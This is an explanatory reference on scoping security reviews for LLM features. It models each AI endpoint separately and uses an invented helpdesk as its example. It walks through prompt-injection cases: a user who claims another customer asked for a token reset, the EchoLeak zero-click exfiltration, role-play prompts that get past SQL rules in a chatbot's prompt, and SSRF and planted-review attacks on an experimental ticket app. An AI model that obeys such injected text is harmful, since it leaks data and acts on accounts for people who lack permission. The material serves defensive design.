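# Treating each AI endpoint as a separate attack surface in application security reviews

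## What a security review examines, and what counts as an AI endpoint

In an application security review, people systematically look for ways that someone could misuse a software product and decide what has to change. Companies review websites, mobile apps and the services behind them, often before a release, and the basic methods are decades old. In the last few years, many of these products have gained features that rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. These features include support chatbots and tools that summarise email, search company documents and carry out small tasks for staff. They often have permissions that their users lack, so security teams must decide whether to review such a feature as one more part of the product or as a set of separate places, each with its own review.

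### The ordinary review

Much of a review is threat modelling, which means working out on paper how an attacker could abuse a design. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. These questions can be applied to a hypothetical helpdesk for an online shop, which has a web form where customers type an order number to find out where a parcel is. The browser sends the number to the shop's server, which puts it into a database query and returns a page with the delivery status and address.

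To help teams answer the first question, Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises them to write down what the system is for, who uses it and which assets need protection (here, customers' addresses and their trust in the shop). They then draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for the components and arrows for the data that moves between them. The diagram deliberately leaves out most detail. On it, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties with different permissions. One boundary runs between the browser, which the customer controls, and the server, which the shop controls. When a request crosses a trust boundary, the server often has to check who is making it and whether they are allowed to, and it may have to validate or reject the data.

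The boundaries show where an attacker could start. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. In practice, this means every point where someone who isn't fully trusted can put data in, take data out or trigger an action. That includes paying customers and, for many purposes, employees. The form's attack surface is bigger than the visible box, because anyone can write a small program that sends the server the same kind of request with any contents they like.

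A review also examines where the data ends up. A sink is a component, such as a database, browser or command line, where unchecked data can do harm. If the server pastes the order number into its database query unchecked, a customer can type a fragment of database language instead of a number and change what the query does. This attack is called SQL injection. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* explains that many sinks have safe uses, and that a vulnerability exists only if user-controlled data can reach the sink without proper checking.

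Then the team lists threats. Microsoft wants each one to name the attacker, the conditions the attack depends on, what the attacker does and what follows from it. An entry might describe a logged-in customer who enters somebody else's order number and gets that person's address, because the server checks that the order exists but not who placed it. The team rates how bad that would be, files a task to fix it and later tests the fix. OWASP's code review guide also lets a team accept a risk because other controls make it tolerable, tell users about it or, as the least preferable option, do nothing. The address leak ought to hold up the release, but an error page that shows the server's version number probably wouldn't.

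All this takes time, so someone has to set the scope, meaning which components the review covers and how many hours it gets. *LLMs in Applications*, from Include Security, a consultancy that tests software for clients, explains that testers miss cases when they have too few hours, but that past a certain point extra hours find very little. Microsoft suggests at least two hours for a threat modelling session, and the first hour is usually spent getting everyone to agree on how the system works. If two hours won't cover the system, it advises splitting the system into smaller pieces and modelling them separately. Dividing a product into pieces is therefore already normal practice, and the disagreement over AI features is about where to divide it.

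### One request to a model and back

The order form is easy to review because anyone who reads the code can see that the number goes to one query and nowhere else. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, threat modelling developed around software like that, with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing, and AI systems break many of those assumptions. The method still seems useful, since Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that its four questions help with systems that contain LLMs. The questions are harder to answer for these systems, and knowing what goes into a model call helps explain why.

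For each call, the application sends the model a body of text called the context. It normally includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the earlier conversation, and often material from other sources. With retrieval, the application searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that look relevant. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also describes models that fetch documents themselves partway through a task. With stored memory, notes from one session go into a file or database and are added to the context of a later session.

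Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that what the user types is only a small part of the text in a call. The company's programming assistant, Claude Code, used to encourage users to save memories by hand but now saves them automatically. A single call can therefore contain text from several authors, some of whom wrote their part weeks earlier for another purpose. Any of them might attempt prompt injection, which is planting text in the context that makes the model act against the intent of the developer or user.

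A tool is a function or API (a programming interface, through which one piece of software makes requests of another) that the application lets the model call. "Call" is a loose word for it, because in the usual arrangement the model runs nothing. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Suppose the helpdesk has a chatbot, and a logged-in customer asks it to reset the access token on their account:

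1. The browser sends the message to the helpdesk's server, which checks the login.
2. The server assembles the context: system prompt, message, a couple of help articles, and a description of each tool on offer, including one that resets tokens. It sends all this to the model.
3. The model replies with a request for the reset tool and an account number to use.
4. The server's code reads that request and calls the shop's account-management API, using a credential that belongs to the server.
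5. The server sends the model everything so far plus the API's response.
6. The model generates a sentence to tell the customer that the reset worked, and the server passes it to the browser.

Steps 3 to 5 can repeat. When the model keeps choosing tools until it finishes a task, developers call it an agent, which Anthropic defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

This differs most from the order form at step 4. Ordinary code performs the reset under the helpdesk's credential, but the model chose the operation and filled in the account number, whereas a programmer chose the form's operation in advance. The server can still refuse the operation at this point or limit what the model can choose. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends, as general good practice, that the model should not fill in values the application already knows. In its refund example, the code supplies the order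 number and the model can only request the refund. With some tools, the application's server can't intervene at this point. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and a search has usually happened before the application receives any record of it.

### The unit of review

Applications usually send the list of tools a model can use with each request. OpenAI has developers declare functions this way, and its examples include looking up a user's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. Two features can therefore use the same model at the same address and have very different powers. A reviewer who examined only the model or only the address would miss this difference.

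An AI endpoint is one place in a product where software calls a model, together with that place's own input sources, the data and tools the model can reach, the credentials it uses, and the destinations of its output. It need not have a web address. This definition follows the first question Include Security asks when scoping a test, which is what the model can access. The firm works on the assumption that a user can potentially read or do whatever the AI component can. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe the same idea from the attacker's side in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, where they note that a string of text that does nothing in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

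An agent that calls the model forty times in one loop is still one endpoint, as long as the inputs, tools, credentials and outputs stay the same. If it hands part of the work to a second agent with different tools, the second agent is another endpoint.

The word "endpoint" already had two meanings in computing. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) treats an API as a collection of endpoints to which other software sends requests. On the web, an API endpoint is roughly a URL. For corporate IT departments, an endpoint is hardware, and TechTarget's *endpoint device* entry includes laptops, phones, printers and even smart meters. A competing definition within AI security, from a vendor-contributed article in The Hacker News, covers any interface through which a user, application or service can communicate with a model, including administrators'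 dashboards. That definition suits a company that hosts its own models and worries about leaving a server open to the internet, but it works less well for application review because every feature in a product may use the same interface.

Three awkward cases test the definition.

The first is a scheduled job that runs every few minutes, sends text to a model and saves the result. It has no URL, so a list of the product's web addresses would not include it. It still counts as an AI endpoint because it has input sources, credentials and a destination for its output.

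The second is one URL that serves two features. For example, a helpdesk's customer chat and its staff assistant might both send messages to the same address, where the server picks the tool list according to who has logged in. An API gateway, the component that receives requests and routes them, applies rules such as login checks and rate limits per API endpoint, as Chandramouli and Butcher describe, so it treats the two features as one. They are two AI endpoints, because the people writing to them and the tools behind them differ. Applied literally, this definition would give a shop a new endpoint for each membership tier if its best customers got one extra tool. A reviewer can reasonably merge near-identical cases and assume the longest tool list for all of them, but merging causes false alarms. If the customer chat were merged with the staff assistant, the threat list would fill up with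 customers using staff tools that the server never offers them.

The third case is the hardest to fit to the definition. The shop pays for a shared-document service, and an administrator switches on its new "ask your documents" button. The shop's code contains no model call, and its reviewers can read neither the vendor's code nor the system prompt. But a model can now access the shop's files, and the shop decides whether the feature stays on and which accounts it connects to. The feature therefore counts as an AI endpoint, although only the vendor can supply some of the details needed to describe it. The shop may not know how many model calls the button triggers. Recording the feature as one endpoint until the vendor explains is a compromise, but it is better than leaving it off the list because the code belongs to someone else.

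### Three endpoints in one helpdesk

The invented helpdesk has three AI endpoints. Endpoint A is a customer chatbot, similar to one in Include Security's guide, that answers from public support documents and can call an account-management API to reset a token. Endpoint B is a scheduled job that uses a model to summarise each new email to the support address and saves the summary as a note on the customer's ticket. Endpoint C is an assistant for support staff that reads ticket notes, answers questions about them and can issue refunds.

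| | A: customer chatbot | B: email summariser | C: staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A customer's message | A timer | A staff member's message |
| Whose text reaches the model | Customers; authors of help articles | Anyone who can send email to the shop | Staff; whoever shaped the ticket notes |
| Tools | Account-management API | None | Ticket notes, refunds |
| Credential | Service account that works for every customer | Database account that can add notes to any ticket | Service account that can read all notes and refund any order |
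| Where the output goes | Customer's browser; account system | Ticket notes | Staff member's browser; payment system |

Of the three, B takes in text from the widest range of people, although it looks the most harmless because its model has no tools and no one talks to it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's types of attacker include people who control emails or tickets that a model may later summarise, and these people don't need an account with the shop.

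The claim under examination is that A, B and C each need their own entry in the product's list of AI endpoints, their own threat model and their own tests. The separate reviews would not have to be equally long, since Include Security would give fewer hours to a component with little access. A team short of time could instead review all three in one session as "the AI features". Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI lends this some support. Microsoft finds that failures often occur where components meet rather than inside a single component, and C reads what B wrote.

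## How text sent to a model gains the product's permissions

The case for reviewing A, B and C separately starts from the worry that anyone who gets text into a model's context may also gain some use of the product's permissions. In prompt injection, as in SQL injection, a stranger supplies what should be data and a program acts on it as an instruction. If the two problems were really alike, the shop could fix prompt injection once, in a shared code library, and review its AI features like any others.

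### Why the database fix does not carry over

The order form is open to SQL injection if the server pastes the order number into its query, because the database then parses both as one command. With a parameterised query, the server sends the query with a placeholder for the order number and sends the number separately. The database parses the command from the query alone, then uses the number only as a value to compare with stored order numbers. If a customer types SQL into the form, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds nothing.

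In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that a model has nowhere to put such a placeholder. The application turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, to compute a probability for each possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. All the earlier tokens go into that calculation, whoever wrote them. Applications usually mark which part came from the developer and which from the user, but those marks are tokens as well. Training makes the model likely to follow the developer's part, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

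David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter who runs it sees nothing odd. This is indirect prompt injection. A placeholder for the CV wouldn't prevent it, because the model has to process the CV's words to judge them.

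Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but sees little value in lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also warns against any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

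A low failure rate offers less protection than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and attempts are independent, someone who makes a thousand attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. But a team that watches its logs might block an attacker long before the thousandth attempt, which is one reason David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

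Prompt injection may yet be fixable, since somebody could build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C says only that there is "a good chance" it will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. But Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on generative AI security, has become less optimistic. He told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, in that careful developers could largely avoid it. He now considers that assumption false, and thinks attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

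David C's alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In ordinary software, a developer can prevent this by making the component check who is making the request. A language model does that check by processing text, so an attacker can interfere with the check too. The designer therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes fail, and limit the damage when it does. If the model has tools, David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. If the risk is still too high after precautions, a company may have to do the job without an LLM.

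### How Eve gets Bob's token

Include Security's working rule, that a user can reach whatever the model can reach, leads to much the same conclusion. The rule is sensible for a review even when a tester tries for days and doesn't get through, because one tester's failure is weak evidence that the next attacker will fail.

The firm illustrates the rule with the chatbot on which the helpdesk's endpoint A is based. Its system prompt instructs the model to let users reset only their own access tokens and to refuse all other requests. The account-management API behind it makes no checks of its own. A user called Eve logs in and asks the chatbot to reset Bob's token, and it refuses. She then says that Bob has asked for the reset, and the model treats the request as Bob's, resets his token and gives Eve the new one. If the token gives access to another service, Eve can now use that service as Bob.

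The application identified Eve correctly and put her name in the context both times, but her name was only more text there, and the model's output followed her story instead. Bob's account was protected only by a sentence in the system prompt, because the API obeyed any request that came with the chatbot's credential. Include Security made up this exchange to illustrate a design flaw, so it isn't evidence of how often the trick works. A good current model might well refuse Eve's second message too, but the shop would still be relying on the model to refuse every such message from every customer, even after each change of model.

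The firm would rather take the reset tool away altogether and have the chatbot explain to customers how to do it themselves. If the shop insists on resets by chat, the firm suggests splitting the request in two:

1. The model generates only the body of the request, which in the example is a single field that names the action.
2. Ordinary code attaches Eve's own credential in the authorisation header, a part of the request that the model can neither read nor change.
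3. The interface asks Eve, outside the chat, to confirm that she wants a reset.
4. The API looks at the header to see who is asking and resets that person's token.

Now, even if Eve tricks the model into adding Bob's name to the request, the API identifies the user from the header and resets Eve's token. OpenAI's advice not to have the model supply values that are already known would also have helped, since the server would have filled in Eve's account number. The header does more, because the API now checks permissions itself and the chatbot no longer needs a credential that works on every account.

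Eve's credential also has to stay out of the model's context. In its 2026 Top 10 list of risks for LLM applications, OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover any hidden text the model receives, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

A web tester would recognise the original flaw because the order form that gave out a stranger's address lacked the same permission check. In an ordinary review, the reviewer could have caught the flaw by asking what the API checks, but could also have missed it by reading the clear rule about tokens in the system prompt and counting that as the check.

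### Writing the gap down

The notation that follows is this reference's own. It turns Include Security's rule into a list that a reviewer can fill in. For an AI endpoint e, let W(e) be its writers, meaning everyone whose text can reach the model's context there. Let C(e) be its capabilities, which are all the things the model can read, do or send. For each writer w, let A(w) be what w may already do without the model's help. The endpoint's excess authority is then

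X(e) = {(w, c) : w ∈ W(e), c ∈ C(e), c ∉ A(w)}.

Each pair on the list joins a writer to something that the model can do and the writer may not.

When Eve is logged in to a session at endpoint A, in a shop with n customers, text from two people can reach the model, Eve and the employee who writes the help articles. Eve may read the articles and reset her own token. The employee may read and edit articles but has no access to customers' accounts. Under the shared service account, the model can reset any of the n customers' tokens. Eve may not reset n − 1 of them and the employee may not reset any, which makes 2n − 1 pairs of a person and a reset that person may not perform. With 10,000 customers, this one session has 19,999 such pairs.

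| Design of endpoint A | What the model can do in Eve's session | Excess authority |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Read help articles; reset any customer's token | 2n − 1 pairs, including (Eve, reset Bob's token) |
| Eve's credential in the header | Read help articles; reset Eve's token | 1 pair: (article writer, reset Eve's token) |
| Eve's credential, and Eve must confirm | Read help articles; ask Eve to confirm a reset | None, provided Eve reads before she clicks |
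| No reset tool | Read help articles | None |

The new credential removes all of Eve's pairs and leaves one of the employee's. A malicious employee could plant a line in an article about delivery times that makes the model request a reset whenever a customer asks about delivery. The harm would be small, perhaps some software that stops working because it still uses Eve's old token. But the pair shows that a reviewer has to ask who can edit a public document as well as who can read it. Include Security says that public documents add little attack surface because they contain nothing private, which is true only of reading them. The firm's confirmation step deals with the remaining pair, as long as customers don't click "yes" out of habit.

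The reviewer has to calculate the pairs separately for each session. If the reviewer pooled every customer's session, the repaired chatbot would appear able to reset every token, and (Eve, reset Bob's token) would return to the list even though no session allows it. A single pair that connects an outsider to the refund tool could cost the shop more than thousands of pairs about reading order dates, so the number of pairs doesn't measure the danger.

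### When the user is allowed to see everything

Using Eve's credential works because Eve is the person the shop needs to restrain. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files, already followed strict permission rules. Those rules did not stop EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Aim Labs found in Copilot.

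The attack on Copilot began with one email from someone who had no account with the victim's company. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, classifies it as zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. Copilot used retrieval, so a stranger's email could end up in the same context as the victim's confidential documents. Text planted in the email then made the model output private data in a form that sent it outside the company. To succeed, the attack had to evade a Microsoft classifier for injected instructions and a filter that removed links.

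Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen attacks of this kind on a dozen products. In these attacks, the model puts private data into a link's address, and the attacker's server records the data when somebody clicks the link. Willison calls the three conditions that make the attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Most useful office assistants have the first two by design.

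In the notation, the writers are the worker and the outsider, and the capabilities are reading the worker's mail and files and sending data to an outside address. The worker is allowed to do both, so if the worker were the only writer, excess authority would be empty and the endpoint would pass. The outsider is allowed to do neither, which adds two pairs to excess authority. A reviewer who checked only whether Copilot ever showed people files they weren't allowed to open would have found nothing wrong. Aim Labs made the same point about the email, which it called "underprivileged" and thought should never have come into contact with privileged data.

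This example also shows two weaknesses in the notation. First, the ability to send data out came from how the product handled the model's output, so a reviewer who copied C(e) from the developer's list of tools would have missed it. Second, the notation doesn't show which pairs combine, and these two are much worse together. Without a way to get the contents out, an outsider who can make the model read a file can spoil an answer but can't steal anything. A reviewer can use the list of pairs to decide where to look, but still has to work out which of them combine.

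Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic gives the severity score of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft says that no attacker used it to get at customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI attack*. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that this route existed in a widely sold product with several defences in place, but not that criminals were using it.

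The helpdesk's staff assistant, endpoint C, has the same weakness as Copilot. Staff are allowed to issue refunds, but the ticket notes the assistant reads can contain text from a stranger's email.

### What the incident record shows

OWASP's 2026 list, published in August, provides a rough check on how much real damage prompt injection does. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, but OWASP (2026) also tested the experts' ranking against what it describes as thousands of real-world incidents. Invicti and ReversingLabs, which interviewed Wilson for its article, give the exact figures. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail for its classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's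 *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of practitioners.

Prompt injection ranked first, as in both earlier editions. But by incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Because the vote was weighted so heavily, its rank mostly reflects what practitioners believe.

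OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", arguing that teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This could well be true, since many dangers look rare because people spend money on preventing them. But the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection, or if they often succeeded and nobody found out.

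Prompt injection could also have caused many incidents that the list counts under other categories, if each incident went into only one. The project might file an attack like EchoLeak under sensitive information disclosure, because of its result, and a chatbot tricked into issuing refunds under excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it should have. More cases of prompt injection could be among the 1,075 records that had too little detail to sort, since a victim may know that data leaked without knowing how.

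The defence effect is hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark that attackers are improving faster than models. If that is true and incidents are still rare, either the controls around the models are stopping attacks or the record is missing many incidents. Invicti, which sells security testing, takes the low count as a sign that "the defenses are working", but the count alone can't show that. OWASP treated the opposite mismatch differently. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or programs rely on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and OWASP took the incidents as a warning that practitioners had underrated the risk. Each reading is reasonable, but together they mean that few results in the incident data could have lowered prompt injection's rank.

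Better data could show whether incidents are few because defences work or because the risk is low. If defences explain the low count, companies should be blocking many serious attempts, and products with weak defences should suffer more successful attacks than similar products with strong ones. If the risk is low, attempts should be scarce and even products with weak defences should mostly be fine. Testing this would require counting attempts and successes per product, or per million model calls, and comparing products whose models have similar powers. If professional testers regularly broke into a random sample of live products, good defences would be a poor explanation for the low count, and weak reporting or uninterested attackers would be worth investigating instead.

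Products that accept images, audio or video may already offer an easier test of OWASP's explanation, because Invicti describes attacks hidden in such files as "mostly undefended". If OWASP is right, these products should have more successful injections, relative to how much people use them, than products that accept only text. If they don't, the defence effect becomes more doubtful. The accounts of the list in Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine give the explanation without any such figures, so for now it is a plausible guess.

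OWASP's ranking doesn't show whether prompt injection is a new class of exposure, because a common risk can be old. Confused deputies are older than language models. David C links to their entry in CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, and Eve's trick relied on a missing permission check that any web tester would know. The only new parts are that developers can't fix this deputy by separating instructions from data, and that strangers who never use the product can influence it. The SQL comparison and EchoLeak are decent evidence that both are new.

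The incident data more firmly supports examining what a model can do. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and here the vote matched the incident data. But a model with too much power can do damage without prompt injection, since an honest mistake can delete the same records. The incidents are therefore a better argument for restricting C(e) than for worrying about any particular writer.

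### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

The simplest design response comes from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, relayed by David C. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If outsiders shouldn't have access to a tool, a model reading their emails shouldn't either.

With several writers, the model would keep only the capabilities that every one of them already has:

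C′(e) = C(e) ∩ ⋂ A(w), taken over all w in W(e).

This rule leaves no excess authority, because the assistant keeps only the capabilities that every writer has. But an outsider who emails a company has almost no rights inside it, so an assistant under this rule could summarise the email and do very little else. The repaired chatbot could not even reset Eve's own token after reading a help article, because the employee who wrote the article may not reset it. The shop could get around this by having a second employee approve each article and then treating the text as the shop's own. Its safety would then depend on how carefully that employee reads.

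If an assistant has already loaded a confidential file when it opens the stranger's email, removing its tools at that point doesn't protect the file, because the file's text is in the context and can still leak through the answer. To follow the rule, the application would have to read the email in a separate model call that never receives the file.

David C also points to two papers from 2025 with more elaborate designs. In the first, Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, split the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against a policy before each call. A planted email can supply a false value but can't add a step to the program.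 The policy check matters because a false value may be all the attacker needs, for example when the user asks for a reply to whatever address the email gives.

The second paper, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several patterns for different kinds of task. In one of the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results, so text in the results can't influence it. This would suit a chatbot that only resets tokens and opens tickets, but not endpoint C, whose purpose is to read ticket notes and answer questions about them.

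Larry Maccherone, who runs Lumenize, argues against containment. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's freedom also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He expects security teams to respond with ever more approval steps, and would rather they learned to notice failures quickly and let the system adapt. That might work for a mistake the shop can reverse, like an unwanted token reset, but it helps less with EchoLeak, where the data would have been gone before anyone could learn from the failure.

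Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and permission software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model isn't. This is mostly right for the helpdesk. The shop can know which accounts the credential in the header can access, although it can't know what the model will generate in response to Eve's story about Bob.

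## How model output reaches databases, browsers and internal services

Endpoint B, the email summariser, has no tools, so a malicious email can't use it to reset a token or issue a refund. But the shop saves the model's output as a ticket note, and staff open these notes in a browser. If the ticket page puts notes into its HTML unchecked, and an email gets the model to include a script in its summary, the browser runs the script with the staff member's login. The shop's developers may have cleaned every field that customers type into but not the notes, because only the shop's own software writes them.

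This flaw is cross-site scripting (XSS), which is older than language models. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight old web vulnerabilities that attackers can reach through a model in this way. In the paper's account, the model usually exposes an existing weakness by turning an attacker's words into a query, a web address or a piece of HTML, which the application passes to a sink as if its own programmers had written it.

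### Old sinks, new source

Tools that search code for injection flaws follow data from a source, where untrusted text comes in, to a sink, where that text could do harm. The scanner in *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, keeps the usual sinks but treats the output of a model call as an untrusted source whenever an outsider can influence the prompt. A reviewer can do the same by hand, following each model call's output to wherever it ends up.

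The table covers six of the eight classes that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, omitting the two that involve XML parsers and an assistant's stored memory. They recommend specific checks in application code for four of the six. For the other two, template and command injection, the table lists the usual remedies.

| Old vulnerability | What the model produces | Sink that trusts it | Deterministic control |
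|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query | The database, under the application's account | Parse the query and reject anything outside a permitted set; use a read-only account |
| Cross-site scripting | HTML or script in a reply or saved note | The browser of whoever opens it | Encode or sanitise the text before the page displays it |
| Template injection | Template syntax | The server's template engine, which evaluates expressions while filling in pages | Insert the text into a fixed template as a value, never use it as the template |
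| Command injection | An argument for a command-line program | The operating system's shell | Run a fixed program without a shell and pass it checked arguments |
| Missing object-level authorisation | The number of an order, ticket or account | A lookup function or API | Search only among the records that the logged-in user may see |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | A web address | The server's HTTP client | Build the address in code from a checked identifier; refuse internal addresses |

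The first row needs a different fix from the order form's parameterised query, which works only if a programmer wrote the command. If the model writes the whole command, there may be no value to separate out, and the database will run a query the attacker chose. The application therefore has to inspect the query or limit what the database account can do.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found documented cases for the first five rows. In one from 2024, the DeepSeek chatbot decoded a scrambled string into HTML, and the chat page ran the result, which could read the user's session data. In another, the security firm Snyk showed that a hidden instruction in a code repository could make a programming assistant add a command to a routine cloud storage request. A connected tool server then ran both.

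The case closest to the helpdesk is a shop chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who had placed them, the same missing permission check as in the order form. The order numbers were easy to guess, so a stranger could get other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the stranger's message a prompt injection, but the one they print is little more than a polite question. It uses an odd phrase for an email address and contains no instruction to override anything, so a filter that looked for injected instructions would have had little to find.

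The new risk categories also overlap with the old ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's prompt injection category to the standard catalogue entries for XSS and SQL injection, and OWASP's "improper output handling" category to the entry for missing encoding. An attack on staff through endpoint B would fit both OWASP categories.

### From one database chatbot to thousands of repositories

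Researchers described the SQL version first, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues presented the finished study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, at a software engineering conference in 2025. They built a job site whose chatbot used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain had the model turn each question into SQL, ran the SQL, and had the model put the result into words. The chatbot's database account had full permissions on every table.

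With LangChain's default prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote any query the user asked for, including one that deleted a table. The team then added rules to the prompt, one of which was to return only the logged-in user's own data. The attacker got around it in all 20 attempts by claiming to be someone else, as Eve did in the token example. A rule against changing the database also failed every time once the attacker had found the right role for the model to play, although directly ordering the model to ignore the rules did not work.

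All seven models in the study were vulnerable, though two weaker ones couldn't run every test. The team also hired two security analysts, who each had up to three hours on each of five open-source applications and found a working attack on all five. One of the applications, Dataherald, refused any query that would change data, which blocked attacks that relied on such queries. The analysts could still plant text in the database that made the model give wrong answers.

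Those models are old now, and GPT-4 was already harder to trick than GPT-3.5. In a follow-up article, *Words Become SQL* (2025), Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues call that resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation". They list published vulnerabilities in frameworks, including cases where attackers got past the restrictions on tools that were supposed to be read-only. They also concede that public reports of anyone losing a customer database this way are rare, perhaps because companies don't disclose such losses.

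Other groups looked beyond SQL. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents in 2025. Their program found code paths that ended in a dangerous function, had a model write requests likely to trigger them, and reworded the requests according to how far along the path each one got. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. One was in a document search tool with a built-in permission check, which took part of the user's message and ran it as Python code. Liu and colleagues blame developers for relying too much on model output.

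He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 open-source repositories without running them and reported 101 paths from a model to a sink, in 75 projects. Of these, 74 led to code or command execution, 15 to files, nine to SSRF, two to email and only one to SQL. Developers had confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities by publication, so some of the others may be false alarms. Microsoft (2026) found that code execution was possible in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, where a single prompt could start a program on the computer running the agent.

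The largest search, *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covered 39,884 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The researchers confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities by getting an agent to trigger each one. They looked only for command injection, server-side request forgery (SSRF) and path traversal, in which a manipulated file name leads outside the intended folder.

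The researchers' agent often interfered with the tests unintentionally by cleaning up suspicious arguments, for example by escaping a stray quotation mark, before sending them to the tool. In one case, their program had to keep rewording its request until about the seventh round, when the agent finally passed the argument on intact. A tester who tried only once would probably have concluded that the tool was safe.

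The hit rates range from 14 of 20 agents to 75 of 4,772 repositories. Liu and colleagues chose popular agents with web interfaces, while the large scans covered whatever was on GitHub, so neither figure is a good estimate for a commercial product. But in each study, the cause was code that passed model output to a sink without an adequate check.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built one vulnerable application and ran it with seven models to find out how much the choice of model matters. The application, TicketOracle, is a small Python website with a database of concerts, ticket prices and user reviews, and an assistant that answers questions about them. The assistant has one tool, which sends a GET request (the kind a browser uses to load a page) from the server to a given web address and returns the start of the response. The tool is named for fetching event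 data, but no code limits it to that.

The same server runs an administrative API that can list users' details and create or delete users and events. The API listens only on localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, and relies on this restriction instead of requiring a login. The assistant's tool runs on that server, so its requests reach the API. In the notation of the previous section, C(e) includes every administrative function that a GET request can trigger, although an anonymous visitor is not authorized to use any of them.

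The attacker is such a visitor, who can chat with the assistant and post reviews, knows about the tool and can guess common administrative addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried four direct attacks through the chat and one indirect attack:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks for an internal address and works out from the reply whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their details.
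- **State change:** the assistant requests an address that deletes a user or event, and confirms the deletion.
- **Blind request:** the request changes something but returns an empty response, so the researchers checked a log to see whether it had arrived.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides an instruction in a review, and the assistant reads it when an innocent visitor asks about the concert.

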